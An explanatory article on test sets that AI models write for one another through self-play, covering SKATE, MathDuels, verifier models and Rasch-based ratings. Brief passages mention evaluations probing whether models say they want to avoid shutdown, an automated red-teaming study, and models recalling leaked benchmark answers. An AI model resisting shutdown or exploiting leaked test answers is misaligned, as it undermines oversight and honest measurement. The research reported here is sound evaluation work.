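# Test sets that AI models generate by self-play where no standard benchmark exists

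## What a benchmark provides and what is missing without one

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with answers or grading rules, that researchers use to compare AI models. In a curated benchmark, people choose the tasks and check the answers, and many studies use the same set. Some abilities have no curated benchmark, and others have one that no longer separates strong models. In these cases, researchers sometimes have AI models write all or most of the test, called a generated set. The models often do this through self-play, in which different models, or copies of one model, set tasks for each other or compete against each other.

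*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives the basic recipe for a benchmark: split the data into a training set and a test set, allow anything on the training set, rank models on the test set, and let developers compete. The rankings can change the funding of a whole field and the interest in it. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech-to-text benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA, on which the AI methods of the day did no better than plain statistics. Funding then dried up for years. Funding and interest returned after a neural network beat its rivals on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012.

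SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real software, shows what a curated benchmark provides. Its problems come from a defined population, resolved bug reports and requests in 12 open-source Python projects, so a score estimates how often a model can fix problems of that kind. Its answers also rely on human review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. A model passes only if its change makes the failing tests succeed and breaks nothing that worked before, and it never sees those tests. Because everyone runs the same 500 problems, scores can be compared across studies and over time. For example, the best result rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026.

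A generated set starts with none of this. It covers whatever questions the model happened to write, its answers come from a model or a program, and a set generated next month may not be as hard as this month's.

### Never built, near the ceiling, or leaked

People say "there is no good benchmark" about three quite different situations.

In 2022 there was no standard test of whether a chat model says it wants to avoid being shut down, or repeats a user's political opinions. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2023) used a model to write the questions for 154 such behaviours. For most of them, the model wrote thousands of statements, each labelled as one that a person with a given trait would accept or reject. A second model scored how likely each label was to be right, and the researchers kept at most the 500 highest-scoring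 statements per label. Crowdworkers who checked samples agreed with more than 95% of the labels. They also noticed that most statements tested strong versions of a trait and that variety was limited. Agreement on labels is good evidence that individual questions are sound, but much weaker evidence that a thousand of them cover the behaviour, which was hard to check without an older test for comparison.

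In other fields a benchmark exists, but the best models all score near its top. Mathematics with short final answers is the clearest example. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the older sets GSM8K and MATH no longer separate leading systems, and that models already do well on newly released competition problems. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 publish no score on MATH-500, a 500-problem version of MATH, though developers can also leave out a benchmark because of cost or marketing.

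In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approach the highest level anyone has observed. If the scores are indistinguishable but low, the benchmark has only stagnated, and better models' scores may differ measurably again. Their index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. A value near 1 means the gap is too small to distinguish from noise.

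Suppose the best model scores 97% and the fifth 95% on 500 questions. By default, the saturation index counts the 500 questions as about 22 (the square root) so that very large benchmarks do not dominate. This gives 0.89, or "high" saturation, while counting all 500 gives 0.07, or "low". Across benchmarks, the ranking barely changes between the two settings (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of benchmarks keep the same label. The finding that 29 of 60 benchmarks are highly saturated therefore depends heavily on that choice.

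The remaining situation is a leak, where the benchmark exists but models saw its answers in training. This happened to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem text. Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a task's ID. In another case, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem description never mentioned, and GPT-5.2, in its written reasoning, recalled it from the project's release notes.

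A leaked benchmark can also be close to its ceiling, even when scores seem to leave plenty of room for improvement. This was probably true of the 80.9% score. The same audit examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which would put the highest score a model could legitimately reach at roughly 84%.

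Leaked, saturated and missing benchmarks need different remedies. A leaked benchmark needs new tasks, which can be as hard as the old ones. A saturated benchmark needs harder tasks, and its old scores remain useful as a rough check on its replacement. Where no benchmark exists, someone has to define the ability before a model can write questions about it, and there are no old scores to check the new test against.

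### Authors, solvers and verifiers

Suppose two models, A and B, each write ten mathematics problems and then attempt the other's ten. The model that writes a problem is its author, and the model that attempts it is a solver. The author also supplies a reference answer, which is treated as correct in grading. A verifier, which may be a program or another model, decides whether the problem is well posed and whether to accept the reference answer. If A solves seven of B's problems and B solves four of A's, the solve rate, or share of attempts that succeed, is 70% on B's problems and 40% on A's. If A had written its problems specifically to trip up B, B would be the target model.

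A may appear stronger because it is the better solver or because B wrote easier problems. The exchange cannot separate these explanations because no solver attempted both lists. A third model that tried all twenty problems would help, though only the discriminating tasks, those that some solvers pass and others fail, would help rank the models.

Xu and colleagues trace the format to a duel in 1535, in which Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior each deposited thirty problems with a notary and had fifty days to solve the other's. Tartaglia solved all thirty and Fior solved none. With only two players, the result reflected Fior's choice of problems as well as the two men's mathematical ability, though it is usually read as a measure of ability alone.

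### From human adversaries to model authors

The modern practice began with people writing questions against a live model. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied natural language inference, the task of judging whether a sentence follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. They paid crowdworkers to write sentences that a running model would misjudge, and had other workers confirm the right label. They built the test set from the confirmed failures over three rounds, against a stronger model each time, so the first model scored zero on its own round by design. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into a public web platform with four language tasks. Human writers were slow, though, and in the later rounds of Adversarial NLI fewer than one example in ten was a confirmed failure. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language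 Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a model to write the questions instead. It produced half a million questions for a chatbot, and a trained classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%, as offensive. That count is an estimate, since the researchers warn that such classifiers raise false alarms and miss real failures.

### Three ways to generate a test

Models can set problems for each other. In MathDuels, 19 models each wrote 30 problems and attempted everyone else's. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), six models wrote short programs and asked one another what the code would output, which could be checked by running it. Both methods rank the models relative to one another, but the rankings give little evidence of how any model would do on problems that none of them came up with.

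Alternatively, a model can write tasks meant to make one target fail, as in the chatbot study, or researchers can use adversarial filtering, which removes from a large pool the tasks that a chosen model solves easily. Both methods find failures efficiently, but they can't estimate how often the target fails in ordinary use because the tasks were chosen for their difficulty.

The third approach has models play games against an opponent instead of answering questions. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's model o1 to invent and program two-player games, then trained a separate agent on each game through self-play. A language model's score is the share of games it wins against these agents. Nobody has to supply a reference answer because the rules determine the winner, but the score depends on how well the agents play.

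A win rate means little unless the reader knows how thoroughly the opponent searched for good replies. *AdvPlan-Bench* (Kapanova, Kanhai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an opponent that searches without any training. A fixed set of plans won 90% of simulated contests when the opponent drew a single reply, and 82% when it chose the best of eight. The scenarios and the scoring formula are synthetic, so the figures are not evidence about real planning.

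### Generating tasks to train and generating tasks to measure

Kapanova and colleagues describe their self-play as "an evaluation mechanism, not as a training algorithm", whereas much of the research on self-play is about training. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a model proposes a task, a model attempts it, an evaluator scores the attempt, and the solver learns from the score. In systems such as Absolute Zero and R-Zero, which *SCOPE* (2026) reviews, the task proposer and the solver improve together.

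A learner gains little from tasks it always solves and gets no usable signal from tasks it never solves, so the best training tasks are just at the limit of what it can currently do. Tasks from early rounds soon become too easy, so a good task generator keeps adjusting the difficulty. This makes the tasks nearly useless for measuring progress. If the generator always aims for a solve rate of 50%, the learner will score about 50% in every round, however much it has improved.

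A high score in the self-play loop can also mislead. Yu and colleagues point out that models writing the problems drift towards material the solver has already mastered, so pass rates stay high while the solver stops learning. They plot a self-training run in which one small mathematics model climbed from 45.3 to 50.6 in three rounds and then stalled or slipped back. The scores that reveal the stall come from external mathematics benchmarks.

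Label errors also do more harm in a test set, where they cause correct answers to be marked wrong, than in training data, where the other examples mostly outweigh them. Nie and colleagues included examples that no second person had checked among their 162,865 training items, but allowed only confirmed examples among their 3,200 test items.

A set that is good for measuring models can also be bad for training them. It should include tasks that weak models can't solve, because those tasks distinguish the strong models from one another, but a weak model would learn nothing from them. Training on the set also makes it unreliable as a test, which is what happened to SWE-bench Verified.

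Researchers who train by self-play therefore usually measure their results on outside benchmarks. *GameSmith* (2026) trains on generated games and reports results on 13 existing benchmarks. *J-Zero* (2026) stops training when the average score on either of two groups of outside benchmarks, 14 in all, begins to fall, and uses the last version before the decline as the final model. Choosing the stopping point on the same benchmarks that supply the reported results probably inflates those results a little. Without outside benchmarks, a generated test set would have to provide the signal to stop.

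## How models write test problems for one another and how the answers are checked

A model writing problems to defeat other models can write a hard problem or a broken one, since both will produce wrong answers. The contest rules therefore have to reward difficulty while excluding questions that nobody could answer correctly. SKATE restricts models to writing questions whose answers a computer can work out. MathDuels accepts any mathematics problem whose answer is a single expression and uses a model to catch mistakes.

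### Fifty rounds of SKATE

Six models played the main game that Gould and colleagues report: Claude Haiku 3, Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. In each of 50 rounds, every model wrote one question about the output of a Python program, and all six answered it, including the one that wrote it.

An author has three tries per round to produce an acceptable question. The program must run without error in a sandbox, an isolated environment that executes the code and records its output. The author must also supply nine different wrong answers, and the question must not resemble the author's earlier ones. The software measures resemblance by using an embedding model to convert each question into a list of numbers, then calculating one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists. The result must exceed 0.336, a threshold that Gould and colleagues chose after examining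 2,977 generated questions. After a failed try, the author receives a description of what went wrong. If all three tries fail, the author contributes no question to that round but still answers the other models' questions. The similarity rule covers only an author's own questions, so two models can write nearly the same question.

The prompt describes a points system. A model earns one point for writing an acceptable question and one for each question, including its own, that it answers correctly at least 55% of the time. It earns no extra point when an opponent fails its question, but the opponent misses out on one. The best questions are therefore ones that the model can answer and its opponents can't. The prompt tells models to aim for questions on which they would score between 60% and 80% themselves, because anything above 80% is probably too easy for their opponents as well. The points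 are only an incentive within the prompt, and Gould and colleagues rank the models with a separate rating formula.

In the main game, authors see their past questions and their own scores on them, but not their opponents' scores, so they have to judge how hard a question is for others by how hard they find it themselves. This limit may not matter much, because showing authors every question and every score barely changed the ranking in a trial with four players. GPT-4o, Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 began with questions that were too easy for themselves, and the other three began with questions they could not answer. Most responded to their own results by moving towards a middle level of difficulty. The two Sonnet models' questions also became harder for their opponents during the game.

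SKATE puts each multiple-choice question to each solver many times, because a single answer is a noisy measurement. On ten trial questions, Sonnet 3.5's accuracy depended heavily on the order of the options and on which wrong options appeared. For each try, the software draws three of the nine wrong options at random, adds the right answer and shuffles the four. It stops when the standard error, √(p(1−p)/N), falls below 0.05, where p is the share of right answers so far and N is the number of tries. A solver that is right half the time needs about 100 tries, and one that is right 90% of the time needs about 36.

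The stopping rule is weak at the extremes. If a solver gets everything right in the first batch, p is 1, the formula gives an error of zero, and sampling stops. With batches of ten, for example, a solver whose true accuracy is 90% would have a 35% chance of getting a perfect score this way. Guessing also raises scores. A solver that works out the output 40% of the time and guesses otherwise will average 55%, which is the pass mark.

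### Three stages of writing in MathDuels

Xu and colleagues used 15 models as 19 contestants, since four models entered twice, once with high reasoning effort and once with low. Each contestant wrote 30 problems, spread evenly over six areas of mathematics, and each of the other 18 attempted every problem once.

Writing a problem takes three stages. Given an area such as algebra, the model first writes a prompt that asks for a hard problem in that area. It then receives its own prompt and produces a problem with an answer. Finally, it rewrites the problem one or more times so that it requires deeper reasoning. The instructions mention the contest and call for a hard problem, but the model chooses the content and strategy. Writing the prompt first makes the model consider what would make a problem hard before writing one. It also adds variety, since each new prompt tends to follow a different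 strategy.

To find out what each stage contributes, Xu and colleagues had the four strongest author models write problems with one, two or all three stages.

| How the author writes the problem | Solvers' errors in 432 attempts | Error rate | Error rate when solvers can run code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 22 | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| Prompt, then problem | 41 | 9.5% | 6.9% |
| Prompt, then problem, then harder variant | 108 | 25.0% | 21.1% |

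The rewriting stage caused most of the effect, adding 67 errors, while the prompt-writing stage added 19. Running code helped solvers only a little, so heavy arithmetic accounts for little of the difficulty. Letting the models that wrote the problems run code also changed little. Xu and colleagues report an error rate of 21.8% for that version, but at that rate their 84 errors would imply about 385 attempts, not 432.

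Some of the rise in the solvers' error rate to 25.0% may come from faulty problems, because each rewrite gives the authoring model another chance to introduce an ambiguity or miscalculate the answer. However, the verifier excluded few problems in the full contest, which suggests that real difficulty explains most of the rise, provided that the verifier is reliable.

Problems that looked advanced were not always the hard ones. GPT-5.2 wrote a question about the homotopy groups of a mapping torus, an object from graduate-level topology, and 89% of attempts succeeded. Only 58% succeeded on another of its questions, a few lines long, about the number of ways to colour the corners of a regular 12-gon red, blue and green under certain conditions, treating rotations and reflections as the same. The terms in the topology question point to the required method, and a solver that knows the method can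 follow it. The colouring question contains no such hint, so the solver has to find a way of counting before it can calculate anything.

### Programs that settle the answer

There are four common ways to decide whether a solver is right, and the choice largely determines which subjects a generated set can cover.

| Method | What it needs | Where it works | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | A program that produces or tests the answer | Program output, calculations, games and puzzles with fixed rules | A correct answer to a question that measures little |
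| Symbolic comparison | A reliable reference answer in a standard form | Mathematics, and science with short formal answers | Rejecting right answers written in an unexpected form |
| A model as verifier | A model that can follow the question | Any subject where a question has one defensible answer | Repeating mistakes that strong models share |
| A model as judge | Criteria for a good answer | Essays, role-play, advice, debate | Disagreement between judges |

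When the reference answer comes from running code, it does not depend on the ability of the model that wrote the question. In SKATE, Haiku 3.5 wrote no questions that it could reliably answer itself, but the sandbox still supplied the right answers. *Ask-E* (2026), which tests how well models can write questions at a given level, argues that a generated benchmark can only evaluate models weaker than the one that wrote it. That limit is real when the model has to work out the answers itself, but running the code removes it.

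Questions about code can also cover subjects other than programming. Gould and colleagues give the example of finding the remainder when 137²⁵ is divided by 143. A one-line program prints 111, while a person would notice that 137 is 6 less than 143 and work with powers of −6. Other examples involve turning a die, finding a route through a network and looking for a winning move in Connect 4. For chess endgames with up to seven pieces, a program can look up the best move in a database of solved positions. The researchers and GPT-5 wrote these examples to show what was possible, but the contestants kept to programming and algorithms when free to choose. A solver that can run code could easily answer every question, so the method only works on models without their usual tools.

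For some tasks, a program can check an answer without being given the correct one in advance. A proof in the formal language Lean can be checked by compiling it, and unit tests, which are small programs that check how other code behaves, show whether a solver's code does what the author asked. Gould and colleagues tried an example of each. GPT-5's proof of a simple theorem about divisibility failed to compile, while its code for formatting text passed every test that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. An author may set a false theorem or contradictory tests. Every solver then fails, which does little damage to a ranking but wastes the question.

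Successful execution is weak evidence that a task is worth including. In *BenchMeUp*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2026) used AI agents to build software benchmarks from written descriptions, at an average of 36 minutes and $0.79 per task. The agents check that each task runs in a fresh environment, but Bouzenia and Pradel warn that other aspects of the task's validity still need checking.

Solvers can usually write the answer to a mathematics problem in several ways, so MathDuels uses a rule-based checker called Math-Verify to decide whether, for example, 1/2 and 0.5 are the same answer. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on checking errors, at least 99% of the mathematical answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept just 35% to 58% of correct answers. In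 an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and most of these differed from the reference answer in language, formatting or notation. Checkers can also accept wrong answers. One accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

Grading errors are much rarer when answers are simple. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) estimates that a strict symbolic checker rejected a correct answer, or relied on a faulty reference answer, in about 8.7% of the responses it graded. On problems from AIME, an American competition with whole-number answers, the figure was 0.7%. This supports the MathDuels rule that every answer must be a single expression. Requiring whole numbers would be safer still, but it would rule out many good problems. In a contest, each wrongly rejected answer also makes a problem look harder than it is, so a model can gain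 an advantage by writing problems whose answers take awkward forms, intentionally or not.

### A model as verifier

MathDuels initially treats the author's answer as the reference answer. If every solver matches it, there is no further check. If any solver's answer differs, GPT-5.4 receives the problem, the author's answer and each distinct solver answer with the reasoning behind it. GPT-5.4 then judges whether the problem has a unique, well-defined solution. If it doesn't, MathDuels removes the problem from the contest. Otherwise, GPT-5.4 picks the correct answer from the candidates, and that becomes the reference.

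Kimi K2.5 wrote a problem asking how many subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 contain no two numbers that differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11, and gave the answer as 199. The verifier corrected this to 98. The condition is the same as choosing hours on a clock face that are all at least three hours apart. There is one way to choose no hours, 12 ways to choose one, 42 to choose two, 40 to choose three and 3 to choose four, which makes 98. In another case, DeepSeek V3.2 gave a wrong answer to its own question about an operator in functional analysis, while 15 of 17 solvers correctly found 1/π. Without the verifier, MathDuels would have marked all 15 wrong and treated the problem as extremely hard.

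The verifier excluded 11 of the 570 problems, or 1.9%. The true share of faulty problems could well be higher, because the check runs only when a solver disagrees with the author. If an author makes a natural mistake and all 18 solvers repeat it, or if everyone reads an ambiguous question the same way, the problem stays in. All the solvers succeeded on 39% of the valid problems, and most of those probably never reached the verifier. Faults missed in this way hardly affect the ranking of solvers, since a problem that they all answer alike cannot separate them. They matter much more if someone reuses the problems as a fixed test, because a better model's correct answer could then be marked wrong.

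As Xu and colleagues define this step, the verifier, GPT-5.4, chooses among the solvers' answers. This rule would mishandle the most difficult problems, which the contest is meant to reward. If a model writes a sound problem and answers it correctly but all 18 solvers get it wrong, the verifier must either exclude the problem or replace the correct reference answer with a wrong one. The software may be more flexible than this, as the rating formula allows for problems that nobody solved.

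GPT-5.4, the verifier, also competed and was the best of the 19 solvers. If it makes a mistake as a solver, it may repeat the mistake as the verifier and turn its own wrong answer into the reference. Xu and colleagues tested how much the choice of verifier mattered by repeating the check on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two models agreed on whether to exclude a problem 97.5% of the time, and they selected the same answer for 99.4% of the problems that both kept.

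Despite their 97.5% agreement, the verifiers may differ considerably on which problems are faulty, because any two verifiers that exclude very few problems will agree on most of the set. Suppose that all 11 exclusions were among these 414 problems and that Gemini also excluded 11. If both had picked their 11 at random, they would still have agreed on about 95% of the problems. An agreement of 97.5% means about ten disagreements, so the two lists of 11 would share only six problems.

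The verifiers' agreement on answers is stronger evidence, since two models are unlikely to choose the same wrong expression by chance when several are available. The verifiers differed on only two problems. Xu and colleagues solved both by hand and found that each verifier had been wrong once. They then had each verifier try both problems twice more and took its most common answer, which corrected both errors.

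However, Gemini 3.1 Pro is no more independent of the contest than GPT-5.4. It was the second-best solver and wrote the hardest problems. Both verifiers also read the same arguments from the same solvers, so both could miss a mistake that strong models tend to share. The hand check covered only the two disagreements, so it can't show how often this happens. Checking a random sample of the problems on which the verifiers agreed would give an estimate. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) provides some evidence of GPT-5.4's reliability on another task, judging mathematical proofs. GPT-5.4 disagreed with a cheaper verifier on 17 proofs, and the researchers found on inspection that GPT-5.4 was right on 13 of them.

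### Checking before anyone answers

A contest can avoid some of these problems by having outside verifiers check every question in advance. *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) did this in a tournament of ten models over 3,600 rounds. The model that writes a question also submits a reference answer and a procedure for verifying it. Three models that do not compete, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.7 and GLM-5.2, must all accept the question before the opponent sees it. If the question is rejected, the model that wrote it loses a point.

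The three verifiers rejected 16.4% of the questions. Rejection rates ranged from 8.1% for questions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro to 30.0% for those written by Claude Opus 4.6, even though Opus correctly answered 91.3% of its opponents' accepted questions. When Chen and colleagues read rejected questions, they found calculations that contradicted the submitted answer, and code questions whose output depended on an unstated programming language or library version. Sometimes the model that wrote a question had found a flaw while verifying it and corrected its reasoning, but left the question unchanged.

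Differences in method could explain some of the gap between LivingArena's 16.4% and MathDuels' 1.9%, so the gap doesn't show that MathDuels missed most of its faulty problems. MathDuels repairs a wrong reference answer, whereas LivingArena discards the question. LivingArena also covers more than mathematics, and it rejects a question if any one of its three verifiers objects. If each verifier mistakenly rejected 5% of sound questions, independently of the others, the three together would reject 14%. But LivingArena's verifiers checked every question, so its rate is probably the better guide to how much unchecked material from strong models would fail a strict review.

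A verifier that sees the author's answer may also be too quick to accept it. *ReverseMath* (2026) avoids this by withholding the answer. It starts with a problem whose solution is known, hides one of the given numbers and asks for that number instead. "How far does a train go in three hours at 60 km/h?" might become "How fast is a train that covers 180 km in three hours?" A model then tries to solve the new problem without seeing the hidden number. It can also report that the answer isn't unique or that the text reveals it. The problem is kept only if the model's answer matches the hidden number. This is a much stricter test of soundness, but it removes every problem the verifier can't solve, including the hard ones that would be most useful for comparing the best models.

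When a model checks the answers, contests can cover more than calculation. LivingArena includes natural science, language, and the humanities and social sciences, and Chen and colleagues mention MedEvalArena, in which a group of models validates medical questions. In these subjects, unlike in mathematics, a suspicious answer usually can't be worked out again from scratch. For questions about how readers understand a remark, it seems safer to ask people. *You Really Didn't Get That?* (2026) has eight models write questions about indirect and playful Chinese online comments and has people verify the questions. Each model's main score excludes the questions it wrote.

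### Judging answers that nobody can compute

An essay or a piece of advice has no single right answer, so in many generated sets another model judges its quality. In *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model writes questions in eight categories, including writing, role-play and coding. Two contestants answer, criticise each other's replies and ask follow-up questions over three rounds. Five judges then read the whole exchange, and each chooses a winner or declares a tie. They read one another's reasons, reconsider and decide by majority vote. Unlike MathDuels, *Auto-Arena* excludes models in the contestants' families from judging, so GPT-4 cannot judge a debate involving GPT-3.5. The judges are the five highest-ranked models that remain.

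Two randomly chosen judges agreed 53% of the time before the discussion and 64% of the time afterwards. The second figure is close to the 67% that people reached on MT-Bench, an older set of open questions, but still far below the 99.4% agreement on answers in MathDuels. The judges were models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well do better. The increase after discussion is also hard to interpret, because judges who read each other's arguments can converge on a mistake as easily as on the right verdict.

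In *CoEval* (2026), which is meant for specialised tasks without labelled data, models write both the questions and the grading criteria, and judges from several model families apply the criteria. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) has the competing models judge one another and keeps every question they write, including exact duplicates. This shows what models produce without supervision, but the scores then depend on unscreened questions. Model-written criteria have a similar weakness, because if they omit something important, the judges will miss it even when they all agree.

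### Searching for tasks without a contest

A single model can also search for revealing questions without competing against anyone. An early example is AutoBencher, by Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, with GPT-4 as the author. In a field such as history, GPT-4 proposes five topics and writes 50 questions on each. A target model answers them, and GPT-4 uses its accuracy on each topic to choose the next five. After eight rounds, the system scores the topics on three measures:

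- difficulty, which is the error rate of the best model;
- separation, which is how far the models' accuracies lie from their average;
- novelty, which is how much the ranking of the models differs from what their results on older benchmarks would predict.

The system builds a larger test on the topic with the highest weighted total. A run costs about $15. One topic it found was Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford, on which Gemini Pro ranked sixteenth, compared with sixth on average on older economics tests. Because the system looks for unusual rankings among as many as 40 topics, it will sometimes select a topic whose ranking is unusual only by chance. Writing new questions on the selected topic helps guard against this.

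GPT-4 could not reliably answer its own difficult questions, so Li and colleagues gave it help that the tested models did not have. It read Wikipedia articles for history, economics and science, and wrote Python code to compute the answers in mathematics. For questions in other languages, it wrote the question and answer in English and used a model to translate them. Crowdworkers found errors in about 5% of the results, ranging from 3% in mathematics and economics to 7.2% in science. But a source can support an answer that does not fit the question. One science question asks what happened to ammonoids, a group of extinct molluscs, during the Permian–Triassic extinction, but the reference answer describes a selective extinction they suffered ten million years earlier.

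AutoBencher needs a field to search in, but *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a system that starts from a few trivial tasks and can go in any direction. The author model receives a sample of the tasks found so far and writes a new type of task as Python code, with specific examples, instructions and a scoring method. The code checks answers to tasks that have one right answer, and GPT-4o judges the rest. The author model also tries the task on the target model and adjusts the difficulty. It then compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it if it isn't new in an interesting way. The system records tasks that the target solves consistently as capabilities and tasks that it fails consistently as weaknesses.

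With GPT-4o as both author and target, 5,000 attempts produced 1,330 new tasks at about $0.10 each, ranging from logic puzzles to legal interpretation. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the author, the search produced 2,873 new tasks, many of them more abstract, such as designing languages for imaginary species. About a fifth of GPT-4o's proposals still counted as new after 5,000 attempts, so the search had not exhausted what the model could do.

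Human reviewers considered 92.2% of GPT-4o's tasks clear and valid. The automated scores matched human judgement fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.86 (a measure that combines the share of accepted answers that were right with the share of right answers that were accepted). They matched less well on tasks that people found very difficult, and they were slightly too high overall.

People can also be too generous when judging answers, as one example from Lu and colleagues suggests. The task describes the front, side and top views of a solid object and asks what it is. Two of the views show a triangle on top of a square or rectangle, which suggests a pyramid standing on a block. GPT-4o answered that the object was a square pyramid, 3 units high from base to apex but 5 units high in total. Lu and colleagues present this as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. In MathDuels, a solver's disagreement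 with the reference answer would have prompted a second look, but Lu and colleagues' system has no such step.

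## How solved and unsolved problems become ratings

A contest between models produces a large grid of successes and failures, with a row for each solver and a column for each problem. Averaging a row gives that solver's accuracy, but the averages are hard to compare when the solvers attempted different problems. In MathDuels, no contestant attempts the 30 problems it wrote. Gemini 3.1 Pro at high reasoning effort wrote the hardest set, with an average solve rate of 62.9%, and was the only contestant that did not attempt it.

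Suppose two equally able models would each solve 63% of those 30 hard problems and 90% of all the others. In a contest of 19 models, the one that wrote the hard problems would score 90% and the other 88.5%. In a contest of three, the scores would be 90% and 76.5%, because the hard problems would make up half of the other model's list.

Older models' accuracy also drops when new models join and write harder problems, even though the older models have not changed. Xu and colleagues found that at least one of the previous top three solvers failed to solve 27.6% of the problems written by the two newest contestants, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 8.0% of the other contestants' problems. They count 275 problems by the newcomers, but two contestants would have written only 60 in the main contest, so the comparison may draw on a larger run.

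### Fitting ability and difficulty together

MathDuels corrects for this with the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing. It gives each solver an ability, s, and each problem a difficulty, d:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − d)))

A solver whose ability equals the problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if the solver's ability is one unit above the difficulty and 95% if it is three units above.

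Nobody knows the solvers' abilities or the problems' difficulties in advance, so the software estimates them together. It starts from a guess, predicts the result of every attempt, and adjusts the estimates until they make the actual results as likely as possible. MathDuels fits 10,062 attempts at 559 valid problems this way. At the best fit, each solver's predicted number of successes equals its actual number. A model that solved 70% of a hard list gets a higher ability than one that solved 70% of an easy list, because the other solvers' results show which list was harder.

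If two AI models attempt the same list of problems and solve the same number, the Rasch model gives them the same ability, even if one solved the hard problems and missed some easy ones. The ability estimate depends on the number solved and the difficulty of the whole list. Xu and colleagues' statement that success on a hard problem reveals more about a solver than success on an easy one is therefore a little misleading.

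If every solver solved a problem, lowering its difficulty d always makes the results slightly more likely, so the best estimate of d would be minus infinity. Xu and colleagues prevent this with a small penalty on the square of each difficulty. The penalty should have little effect on the solvers' ratings, but it largely determines the difficulty of the 39% of problems that nobody failed.

MathDuels reports its results on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. Dividing a rating gap by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, converts it back into the units of the formula. GPT-5.4 at high effort has a solver rating of 2268. That is 768 points, or 4.42 units, above Grok 4.1 Fast, the anchor model, whose rating Xu and colleagues fix in advance at 1500. On a problem that the anchor solves half the time, GPT-5.4 should therefore succeed 1/(1 + exp(−4.42)),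 or about 98.8%, of the time. On one that the anchor solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.4 should succeed about 90% of the time. Its lead over the second-best solver, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is only 54 points, which gives it a 58% chance on a problem that Gemini solves half the time.

### Rating the authors

A model's author rating is the mean difficulty of its valid problems. If the model answered one of its own problems incorrectly, that problem's difficulty is capped at the average difficulty of those it answered correctly. If that average is 1300, a problem of difficulty 1700 that the model got wrong counts as 1300, while one of difficulty 1100 still counts as 1100. The cap limits the credit a model gets for problems that turned out hard by accident.

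Unlike in LivingArena, a broken problem doesn't lower its author's rating, because it is excluded from the average. The penalty on difficulties also affects authors' ratings more than solvers' ratings. A weaker penalty would move the problems that everyone solved further down the difficulty scale, which would lower the ratings of authors who wrote many of them.

The overall rating is the average of the solver and author ratings. These are some of the 19 results:

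| Contestant | Solver rating | Author rating | Overall rating | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 2214 | 1624 | 1919 | 1–2 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 2268 | 1473 | 1870 | 1–3 |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 2047 | 1427 | 1737 | 2–6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high effort | 2043 | 1307 | 1675 | 3–8 |
| Grok 4.20, high effort | 1950 | 1020 | 1485 | 7–14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low effort | 1264 | 1226 | 1245 | 16–19 |

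GPT-5.4 was the best solver but not the best author, and it came second overall. It would come first if the author rating counted for less than about 26% of the total. Xu and colleagues weighted the two ratings equally because they consider writing problems as important as solving them, a judgement that the results can't confirm. Even with equal weights, solving affects the order more, because solver ratings span about 1,000 points and author ratings about 600.

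Lower in the rankings, contestants' positions as solver and author differ more. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh as a solver and last as an author, while Gemini 3 Flash at low effort ranked last as a solver and eighth as an author. In the published ratings, the rank correlation between the two roles is about 0.6 across all 19 contestants. Xu and colleagues conclude that solving and writing are partly separate abilities. That seems plausible, but some of the difference is probably noise, since each author rating is based on at most 30 problems.

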